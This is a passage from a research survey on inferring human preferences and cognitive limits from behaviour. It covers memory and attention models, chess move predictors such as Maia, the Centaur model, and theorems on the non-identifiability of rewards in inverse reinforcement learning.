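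Leaving the store out of a model can also distort comparisons between people. The obesity study found differences in how people learned from rewards and suggests that working memory may have contributed, since earlier research had found working-memory impairments in people with obesity. Similarly, a tutoring program that tests a student on three new words straight after showing them may wrongly credit her with fast learning and postpone the next review for too long.

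### Inferring beliefs from actions

Models of forgetting start from a record of what the learner has seen. An observer often has no such record and has to infer from a person's actions what she saw and what she concluded from it. Inverse rational control does this by assuming that a person acts as well as possible given her beliefs, which may be false. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to tasks with continuous movement.

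The test task comes from neuroscience. A "firefly" blinks on a plain, and the player has to steer to where it was and stop close enough to earn a reward. The texture of the ground shows her roughly how fast she is moving, but there are no landmarks, so she has to keep track of her own position. If she keeps stopping short, she may believe she is moving faster than she is, or she may not think the extra distance is worth the effort. The observer sees her true position and her movements, but not what she perceives.

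The method first trains a neural network to play well under every internal model in a chosen range, where an internal model covers how the player thinks the world works, how noisy her perception is and what she finds rewarding. Given a recording, it then generates many versions of what she might have perceived and works out what she would have believed in each. Finally, it looks for the internal model *θ* that maximises

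Σ [ln *O*(*o<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*; *θ*) + ln *π*(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *b<sub>t</sub>*; *θ*)]

summed over every moment *t* and every version. The first term measures how probable the perception *o* is, given her true situation *s*. The second measures how probable her action *a* is, given her belief *b*. The method then generates new perceptions from the improved *θ* and repeats the process.

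Kwon and colleagues tried this on simulated players whose internal models they knew, and the estimates closely matched the true values. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The simulated players always acted optimally on their beliefs, but people also plan badly. The method can attribute a planning failure only to a false belief, noisy perception or an unusual preference. Tests of related methods on people have been small, such as a 2018 test by Reddy and colleagues, cited by Critch and Krueger, that had 12 participants.

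### Inferring what a driver overlooks

A driver can have perfect eyesight and still overlook something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model her as choosing a few objects to attend to and then planning as if nothing else were there. When she overtakes on a motorway, she should attend to the car in front and any car in the passing lane, but she can ignore one parked at the roadside. The probability that she attends to a set of objects *C* is proportional to

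exp(*V*(*C*) − |*C*| + *H*(*C*))

where *V*(*C*) is the reward she will really get if she plans with only those objects in mind, |*C*| is how many there are, and *H*(*C*) is her bias towards or against noticing objects of certain kinds. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may be quick to notice ice, while someone from southern California may tend to overlook it.

The researchers first used a simple grid world. A driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice itself carries no penalty, but a car that drives onto it has a 40% chance of slipping sideways. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, cones and parked cars, then tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 trips.

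They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but not those about parked cars. Overlooking a parked car in her path would have such bad consequences for a driver that she attends to it even if she has a fairly strong bias against doing so. Her behaviour then looks the same as an unbiased driver's. An observer may therefore learn least about the biases that would do the most harm if they ever changed what a driver noticed.

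Banerjee and colleagues also tested an observer that assumes unlimited attention. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, and applied IRL to 100 of her trips. Because this method assumed she had seen the ice, it could explain her driving over it only as random error, heavier discounting of the future or a reward for driving on ice. It still reproduced her behaviour poorly. She had driven over two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

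The researchers chose this scenario to show that IRL can fail, so it isn't evidence of how often IRL fails. They also allowed only a few kinds of extra reward, none of which distinguished the two patches. A more flexible reward function might have fitted her trips better, but it would still have represented an oversight as a desire.

For a more realistic test, the researchers took ten traffic scenes from recordings of real roads and replaced one vehicle in each with a simulated driver who attended to only one other vehicle at a time. In one scene, a driver who notices the car ahead goes around it, while a driver who notices only a car behind continues straight and crashes. The researchers reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 12 minutes of driving each.

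Real drivers would be harder to model than the simulated ones, which chose what to attend to at the start of each scene and never changed it, so they could not notice a hazard late. The researchers also knew what the simulated drivers wanted and which kinds of bias to look for. Kim and colleagues inferred planning depth from recordings of people, but both Banerjee and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues have so far reported results only for simulated agents.

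### What a user recalls of a long conversation

Suppose the head of the law firm spends a month discussing a case with an AI assistant. In the first week, it tells her that a filing deadline is now earlier. In the fourth, she proposes a plan that would miss the new deadline. She may have forgotten the change, skimmed past it or decided to ask for an extension. The assistant should remind her in the first two cases, but in the third a reminder would only waste her time.

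None of the models above would settle this for the assistant. A flashcard program tests learners on each card repeatedly, and records that they saw it and how they answered. The assistant mentioned the deadline once, has no record of whether she read the message and has never asked her about it. She may also have written the deadline in her diary, in which case forgetting it would do no harm. Half-lives fitted to how learners remember French verbs are therefore unlikely to apply to the deadline.

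Several tests of memory in long conversations appeared in 2026, but they mostly measure what the assistant remembers. *AMemGym* (2026) tests whether an assistant keeps track of a user's changing preferences, habits and plans. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) requires an assistant to combine facts from separate sessions and discard outdated ones, for example to work out how much of a grocery budget is left. An assistant could score perfectly on both and still assume that the user remembers everything.

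*Before Bringing It Up* (2026) comes closer, because it examines when an AI companion should mention something it remembers. One user interviewed for the study liked being asked whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet, since the question continued a shared activity without announcing that the companion had remembered it. The same user was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?", two days after a low mood. The companion had remembered the mood but misjudged whether it still mattered. The study also tested five language models on 80 scenarios, but other language models judged the responses, so the scores don't measure what any user recalled.

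*MemUse* (2026) followed real users through 1,872 sessions and randomly varied how much of the earlier conversations the assistant could draw on. Users rated their satisfaction with each session. They could read summaries of their previous conversations before each session, which would have refreshed their memories, so their ratings can't show how well an assistant copes with a user who has forgotten what they discussed.

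A direct test would have the assistant estimate which facts a user still remembers, then ask the user about them without showing a summary first. The questions would remind the user of the facts, so researchers could test each one properly only once.

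## Do machine-learned predictors of people capture their limits?

Models of planning depth, forgetting and attention require a researcher to decide in advance which limits matter and how to represent them. The alternative is to train a neural network on a large record of human choices. If people often overlook threats or stop planning too soon, their choices will reflect this, and a network trained to predict those choices may absorb the effects of the limits without anyone describing them. The network learns what people with those limits tend to do, but it may not model the limits themselves.

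### Weak engines and weak players

Chess suits this approach because websites store hundreds of millions of games with the players' ratings, and because programs far stronger than any person can judge each move. Programmers usually make these programs beatable by capping how many moves ahead the programs search, which is a crude form of bounded rationality. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested whether this cap also makes them play like weaker people. It compared moves from games on the website Lichess with those chosen by Stockfish, then the leading chess engine, when capped at depths from 1 to 15.

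The capped engines chose the player's move 33% to 41% of the time. All of them matched strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest searches gave the best predictions at almost every skill level. A beginner therefore doesn't play like a strong engine with its search cut short. Beginners may still plan only a few moves ahead, because even an engine that looks one move ahead differs from them in other ways: it evaluates the position by expert rules and never overlooks a piece.

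The researchers then built Maia by taking the design of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and training it on human games instead. Maia consists of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. A network takes the position and the last six moves by each player, and outputs the move that a person is most likely to play. Each network did best on players rated close to those it had learned from, predicting 51% to 53% of their moves correctly. The networks also predicted blunders better than the other engines did, though less well than they predicted good moves.

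Maia runs no explicit search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added some, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. (Jacob and colleagues later got a small gain from search by fitting the amount of it to the players.)

Separate networks for each rating level can predict, implausibly, that players at one rating will handle a position correctly, slightly better players will blunder, and still better ones will get it right again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. In 27% of sampled positions, the probability it assigned to the correct move rose steadily with rating, compared with 1% for the original networks.

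*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces the latest version, Maia-3. On a test set of 884,049 positions from fast games, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original networks. Unlike Maia-2, which receives only the current position, Maia-3 also receives the seven before it. Earlier positions make almost no difference to which move is best, but people form plans and stick to them, so the extra positions may account for part of the gain.

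An accuracy of 57% is hard to judge. If 60% of players choose a certain move in some position, a program that has to name one move can't be right more than 60% of the time there. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual accuracy measure for ignoring this natural variability in human decisions. A network trained on everyone at a given rating may also be a poor model of any one player. According to *Matilda* (2026), retraining Maia on a single player's games raises accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from similar players and needs about 20 games.

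### Predicting a mistake without its cause

A beginner who leaves a knight where her opponent can take it may have missed the threat, or she may have seen it and chosen a bad defence, and a tutor would want to know which. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move. Maia could still have learned to represent that thinking during training, for example by failing to register threats when it imitates a beginner.

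Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, looked for human limits in Maia-2, a network that imitates chess players of different ratings. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from the network's internal activity whether each of 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, applied to the board. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed between the beginner and expert settings. When the network imitated a beginner who left a knight undefended, its internal activity still contained the information that the knight was under attack.

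The researchers next retrained only the last layer of the network, which converts this internal activity into a move. On new positions, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The researchers retrained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions about other concepts, which suggests that the retraining had not simply taught them better chess. Layers trained only on the expert setting still reached 80.0% at the lowest ratings.

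So Maia-2 can reproduce a beginner's blunder without the ignorance that may have caused it. The finding may not extend to every predictor. Maia-2 has to detect threats because it also predicts experts' moves, but a network trained only on beginners, like the weakest of the original Maia networks, might not. The 172 concepts also describe only the current position, not plans several moves long, where limits on foresight would matter most.

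### One network for 160 experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) extended the same idea from chess, a single task with clear rules, to psychology experiments in general. They described 160 experiments in plain English, including what each participant saw and chose. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people and covers gambling, memory, learning and planning, among other subjects. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained only new ones, equal to 0.15% of its size.

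Binz and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to what people did. The table converts their scores into typical probabilities (geometric means). The last column shows models that psychologists designed for each task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
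| Choice among three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur did better than the specialised models with new people in all but one of the familiar experiments. The other three rows show results for experiments that were not in its training data. In the second row, the task was about magic carpets instead of the usual spaceships and planets. In the third, people chose among three sources of reward. Psych-101 had experiments with two sources and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so this test differed less from the training data than it seems.

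The last row shows the most ambitious test, because the researchers had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur improved on Llama but scored only 19%. The items came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If these items did too, giving every answer the same probability would have scored 20%.

There is some evidence that Centaur reproduces differences in foresight. The spaceship task, like the one Keramati and colleagues used, separates habit from planning. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play it many times by itself, some runs looked like pure habit, some like pure planning and others like a mixture, as with people. Centaur's uncertainty also tracked people's response times, although nobody had trained it on them.

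*Nature* published the final paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Critics have questioned the large claim in its title and the earlier preprint's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating matching behaviour as evidence that the model and people share cognitive mechanisms. It also argues that judging such a model's results requires carefully examining its training data.

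Predicting people this well may not require an opaque network. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a review of the models that followed Centaur, describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes theories of people's choices as short computer programs. These programs reportedly predicted people as well as Centaur or better, and a psychologist can read them.

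Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a readable theory, proposed by another language model, of how people choose between two products that several experts have rated. According to the theory, people switch between two rules, counting the favourable ratings and following the more reliable experts. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the theory didn't, since these were real failures of the theory and not just unpredictable choices. In some of them, people had picked the product with fewer favourable ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the switch with a weighted average of the two rules, and the new theory predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

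### What language models choose and what they expect of people

Most AI systems that deal with people have had no such training on experiments and rely instead on general language models. Whether a model's own choices show human-like limits is a separate question from whether it predicts people's limits. A model asked to pick a lunch might choose the burger two streets away, yet correctly predict that the office worker, who looks only two steps ahead, will buy the sandwich. Another might choose the sandwich but predict that she will walk to the restaurant for the burger.

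Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that language models expected people to be more rational than they are. An assistant that made this error would take the office worker's sandwich as proof that she didn't want a burger. Developers have since replaced those models. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 described below can't show whether newer models still make the error, because they examine the models' own choices, not their predictions about people.

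In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six models in experiments that other researchers had run on people. In one, the players faced simple programs at rock-paper-scissors. One program usually repeated its move after a win. After a loss, it switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. People beat this program by 2.0 wins on average and the models beat it by 4.5. Another program usually repeated its move after a loss. After a win, it switched to the move that loses to the one it had just played. People beat this program by 6.4 wins, but the models lost to it by 6.4.

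A single tendency may explain both of the models' results. After losing, many of them switched to the move that their last one beats, often more than 60% of the time. For example, a model that plays scissors and loses to rock switches to paper. The first program stays with rock and loses, while the second switches to scissors and wins again. The models did this whichever program they faced, whereas people changed their play to suit the opponent. People also follow rules of thumb in this game, but the rules vary from person to person.

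The other experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. After every round, the game continued with a probability that the players knew. The table shows how often the players cooperated.

| Chance of another round | People | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 33% |
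| 50% | 27% | 38% |
| 75% | 38% | 38% |

People cooperated more when they were more likely to meet again, which makes sense because they then had more to lose from retaliation. The models cooperated often even when there was no chance of a second round, and raising that chance made little difference. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate human rules of thumb and apply them too rigidly.

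However, the averages hide large differences between models. When told that the probability of another round was zero, Claude 3.5 cooperated every time and DeepSeek-R1 never did. When told that the game would last exactly one round, which is the same situation, Claude 3.5 cooperated 37.5% of the time. It seems to have responded to the mere mention of another round. A person who made this mistake would be misreading the problem, not failing to look ahead. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

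In other tasks, models have made fewer mistakes than people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three standard psychological tests. All five did better than people at learning which decks of cards paid off in the long run. In a betting game, people bet little when the odds were nearly even and much more when the odds were good, but two of the models bet about 90% whatever the odds. Someone who used these models as stand-ins for people would overestimate how well people learn and miss how they adjust to risk.

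*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) offers a reason for such differences. People can't fully compute the best move in most games, so their play differs from the textbook solution by some amount *δ*. A language model was trained on the textbooks and can retrieve the solution without computing it, so the limit that produces *δ* doesn't apply to it. If this is right, models will be least like people in famous games, which researchers most often use to compare the two.

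The argument that models retrieve the textbook solution fits some models better than others. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that solution is to defect. When Zheng and colleagues told models there would be one round, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are built for step-by-step reasoning, defected every time. The other four models cooperated between 12.5% and 37.5% of the time, compared with 10% for people. Teo also cites a study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Retrieval can't explain these results, because these models were further from the textbook solution than people were. Teo proposes tests that might settle the matter, such as rewording a game to see whether a model's choices change.

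A model can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. According to the theory it used, a shopper sees jam as a treat in a farm shop and as a staple in a convenience store. Seeing it as a treat makes her care more about quality and less about price, so she buys the more expensive jar.

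As predicted, the models picked the expensive product more than twice as often, on average, when the description suggested a treat. The researchers then varied price and quality slightly to measure how much weight the models gave each. They could do this for only ten of the models, which did not include GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. The theory predicts that quality gains weight and price loses it. Both changes occurred in just 26% of the combinations of model and description, and only one of them occurred in 62%. If each weight had gone up or down at random, both would have matched the theory about a quarter of the time.

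More reasoning did not reliably make the models less sensitive to context. If too little computation caused this sensitivity, more computation should reduce it. The comparison with people is indirect, though, because Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory of human choice and with earlier experiments, not with people who answered the same questions.

### Prediction and explanation

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three achievements that researchers tend to conflate: predicting what a person will choose, giving a plausible reason for the choice, and identifying what actually produced it. Only the third is an explanation. A program that predicts well and then makes up a convincing reason would pass most current tests, even if its reason had nothing to do with the person's. Wang cites an experiment in which people did the same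 about themselves, giving convincing reasons for choices after the experimenters had secretly manipulated the outcomes.

The hardest case for this argument is a model that reasons in words before it predicts. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes one that learned to do this for people's choices between gambles, and reports that the written reasoning contributed to its accuracy. Wang accepts that such reasoning is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation added after the prediction. But the reasoning may help the model predict correctly without resembling anything the person thought.

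Wang argues that an explanation must identify what it is explaining, such as a preference, a rule or a limit on memory, and then pass a test that a mere storyteller would fail. The office worker may not look far enough ahead, or she may prefer sandwiches. Both accounts fit her lunches so far. If someone points out the restaurant before she decides, she should go there under the first account but not under the second.

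Models with explicit limits don't automatically meet this demanding standard either. Kim and colleagues' model has a parameter for planning depth and predicts drivers better when that parameter varies, but this doesn't show that the drivers' foresight varied. Still, an explicit model gives researchers a definite claim to test. Maia-2 provides no such claim about why a beginner loses her knight, and Jiao and colleagues' experiments show only how the network produces the blunder.

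Prediction is enough for some purposes. A chess program can warn a player that people of her strength often go wrong in a position, even if it can't explain why. A system that is supposed to help people get what they want must also identify which choices were mistakes, and predicting choices doesn't do that. Maia learns good moves and blunders in the same way, as moves people make. Researchers used Stockfish to label the blunders, which they could do because chess players want to win. The rewards that participants could earn provide a similar standard in many of Centaur's experiments.

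Stockfish can identify mistakes in a chess player's moves, but there is no comparable tool for checking the office worker's choice of lunch. If she buys the sandwich only because she doesn't think far enough ahead to consider the restaurant, an assistant that ordered whatever a network predicted she would buy would repeat her oversight every day, and the predictions would remain just as accurate.

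## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from what they can work out?

A man spends whatever money he has left over each month. He may prefer what he buys to anything he could save for, or he may never look far enough ahead to consider saving. A program could predict his spending perfectly without showing which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2017 that watching him for longer would not settle it unless the observer assumes something about how he plans or what he wants.

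### One policy, many explanations

Behaviour is the result of applying a planner to a reward function, or *p*(*R*) = *π*. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows the whole policy *π*, meaning what the man would do in every situation, and what each action leads to. Further observation would teach the observer nothing, so the only task left is to split *π* into a planner and a reward function.

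A person's behaviour alone can't uniquely determine both what they want and how they plan. We can pair any reward function with a planner that produces the person's policy *π* whatever reward function it receives. Together they reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, so that behaviour rules out no reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three specific pairs that fit any policy:

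- **A perfect planner that wants exactly what the person did.** The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **An indifferent planner.** The reward is 0 for everything, and the planner follows *π* regardless.
- **An anti-rational planner.** The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

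Any other pair of planner and reward function can also be reversed in this way. If we flip the sign of the reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same.

Suppose spending is really worth 4 to the man straight away, and saving would pay for a holiday worth 10 to him in six months, but he looks only three months ahead. The table shows this explanation, its reversal and the three pairs above. The last column shows what would be best for him if that row's rewards were correct.

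| Planner | Reward for spending | Reward for saving | Best for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Spend |
| Spends whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Save |
| Takes the best option within three months | 4 now | 10 in six months | Save |
| Takes the worst option within three months | −4 now | −10 in six months | Spend |

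All five rows predict that he will always spend, but they imply conflicting advice. If each option could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to him, an adviser who always chose saving could leave him as much as 2 worse off than the better option would, and one who hedged by tossing a coin could still leave him 1 worse off on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever an agent that doesn't know the reward function does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half of the largest loss possible.

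Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither how a perfect planner behaves nor which action is best. Researchers can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a perfect planner in many different environments. The ambiguity in the table can remain however many environments they observe, because the planner is unknown as well as the rewards.

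### Why simplicity does not choose the sensible pair

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner paired with a reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both.

Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns such a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short addition to a program for the policy, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does", turns it into a program for one of the three pairs in the list. Those pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be. Reversing a pair adds only a couple of minus signs, so the explanation that a man wants a holiday and plans badly is about as simple as the explanation that he dreads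 one and plans perversely.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible pair is considerably more complicated than the three in the list. A sensible pair has to separate biases from preferences, and people disagree about where to draw the line. It would therefore contain information about whose judgement it follows, which isn't in the policy. The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false, because the sensible pair would then only tie with the others.

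Tied explanations can still differ slightly in length, and these differences could matter because the usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. But the differences depend on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which any chosen pair has the shortest program. If the adviser broke the tie this way, the result would reflect the choice of language rather than anything about the man.

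Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward function doesn't exclude it either, since its reward function is zero everywhere. Limiting the complexity of the planner doesn't exclude the other two pairs, whose planners only pick the action with the highest or lowest reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would probably still allow a mixture that uses one of the three pairs in some situations and another elsewhere.

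### What the theorem leaves open

People often agree when they explain each other's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from behaviour alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The theorem shows that an observer needs some of these assumptions, but not how many or how strong they have to be.

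It also applies only to evidence about behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, but his confidence suggests that his may be even stronger. She stays in. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that his hand is stronger. Her choice is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it differs, so someone who could inspect that calculation might learn which explanation is true. In a computer program, they would need to know that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability. In a brain, they would first have to find the equivalent of that variable.

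### When the observer knows the planner

An observer who knows exactly how a person plans may still be unable to work out from that person's behaviour what the person would do if they were more patient. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove this for people who discount the future in almost any way, including hyperbolically.

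As the fork example showed, people who discount hyperbolically can change their minds as time passes, so the observer also has to know how they deal with that. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person thinks a gym membership is worthwhile before she joins, but once she has joined she would rather go home than exercise. A naive person joins and never exercises, a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't join, and a resolute one joins and sticks to the plan. The result holds for all three types, with Boltzmann-style random errors added.

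A simpler version of the savings example shows the ambiguity. The man gives next month's rewards half the weight of today's, and spending is worth 4 to him now. Saving might give him nothing today and 6 next month, which he values at 3. Or it might give him a satisfied feeling worth 3 today and nothing next month. He makes the same choices in both cases, and makes mistakes equally often. But if he gave next month full weight, he should save in the first case, since 6 is more than 4, and spend in the second. Watching him next month doesn't help, because nothing he does then affects whether the reward arrives.

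Skalse and Abate show that, for any true reward function, there is another that fits the person's behaviour equally well but implies different behaviour for someone who weights the next step differently. They assume that every sequence of choices ends after a limited number of steps, that actions have some effect on what happens next, and that rewards can take any values. Their definition of discounting also covers people who plan only up to a cut-off. But someone who looks three months ahead gives next month the same weight as someone who looks ahead without limit, so for that comparison they prove only that the ambiguity arises in some environments.

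An adviser could resolve the savings example by assuming that the man doesn't enjoy moving money into an account for its own sake. That seems reasonable, but it is an assumption about what he values.

### When the observer's model is slightly wrong

Observers never know exactly how a person plans. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discussed earlier, showed that a mistake about discounting can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong it can be. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1. If the observer has the discount factor even slightly wrong, he can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5,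 which Skalse and Abate consider very large. The same is true if he is slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

An extreme case shows how a tiny mistake can do this. The man gives next month 99% of today's weight, but the observer believes it is 98%. Spending is worth 1 to him and saving is worth nothing, now or later. The observer could conclude that saving brings him a loss of 980 today and a gain of 1,000 next month. At 98%, the gain is worth 980 today and cancels the loss, so spending is the better choice. But at the correct 99%, the same rewards make saving worth 10, and an adviser who used them would tell him to save.

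The theorem is about the worst case among all possible reward functions, including ones with huge gains and losses that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't one of them.

They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. For example, someone who slightly prefers spending might spend 50.5% of the time, and someone who slightly prefers saving might spend 49.5% of the time. They behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure of error in the reward ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Getting a nearly indifferent person's preference backwards counts as a maximal error, although it would do her little harm.

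Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they too found a bad worst case. When actions can vary continuously, they could always construct a person who was arbitrarily close to the observer's model but whose behaviour made the observer badly wrong about what the person wanted. They did this by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer saw, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

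They then proved that the expected error is limited under a further condition:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average difference between the true and assumed policies

where the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward function's parameters change, and *c* measures how sharply it does so. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that break this condition, but the biases they simulated mostly gave results consistent with it.

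For a short-sighted person, they also give an upper bound on the policy difference itself, proportional to the error in the discount factor. This bound can be very loose. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, it allows a difference of 50, although no set of probabilities over five actions can differ from an even spread by more than about 1.6 on this measure. The result shows that the policy difference shrinks to zero as the model improves, but it gives little information about the size of the difference for a typical mistake.

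Hong and colleagues also tested their result on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. People often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, which could mislead an observer that assumed skilled play. The observer's estimates improved as the researchers shifted its model of the player from near-perfect play towards one trained on these people's moves.

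The two sets of findings differ mainly because of what the observer already knows. In Lunar Lander, the observer was missing only one number, the position of the pad, and the reward function could not include gains and losses of 1,000 that cancel out. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow any reward function. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and use a measure of error that can be tiny for two reward functions with opposite rankings. Improving the model of the person is therefore likely to help when the observer has already narrowed down what the person could want, but is much less certain to help otherwise.

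### Biases that reveal preferences

A person's bias can even make her preferences easier to infer, if the observer knows about the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver who might care more or less about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars however much she cared about speed, so her driving revealed almost nothing about that preference. When she planned only three or five steps ahead, she went off the road to overtake if she cared a lot about speed and merged if she cared less.

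The observer knew how many steps ahead the planner looked and had to choose among four possible preferences, so guessing would give each a probability of 25%. It typically gave her true preference a probability of 25% when she planned seven steps ahead, 44% at five steps and 50% at three. Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in small artificial environments, where all but one of the biases they tried made inference easier at some strength. Many other strengths made it harder, so this doesn't show that biased people are generally easier to understand.

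The advantage also disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as if they made only random errors, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Assuming random error did more harm than mistaking a planning cut-off for steep discounting, or the reverse, and was often worse than assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength.

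These tests used only simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that real people's preferences are unknown, so there would be nothing to check the inferences against. Asking people what they want would not solve this, because researchers would first have to decide how far to trust their answers.

### Learning the planner where the goal is known

An observer who already knows what the man wants in some situations could use them to try to learn how he plans. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated people moving around small grids with rewards in some squares. They trained a neural network on 7,000 grids with known rewards to imitate a simulated person's planning. They then kept the network fixed and, on 1,000 other grids, adjusted the rewards they gave it until its output matched what the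 person did.

They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards. In one version, the network started as a near-perfect planner, on the assumption that people are close to rational. In another, it started without that assumption. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn if it used the inferred rewards. The average covers twelve simulated people, six with different biases or none and six who also made random errors.

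| Method | Average | Short-sighted person | Short-sighted person with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 81.0% | 95.6% |
| Learn both, starting near-rational | 86.4% | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| Learn both, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 77.0% | 90.8% |

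Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, but not for the short-sighted person who made no random errors. In the third row, where nothing was assumed about rationality, the inferred rewards were almost useless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies.

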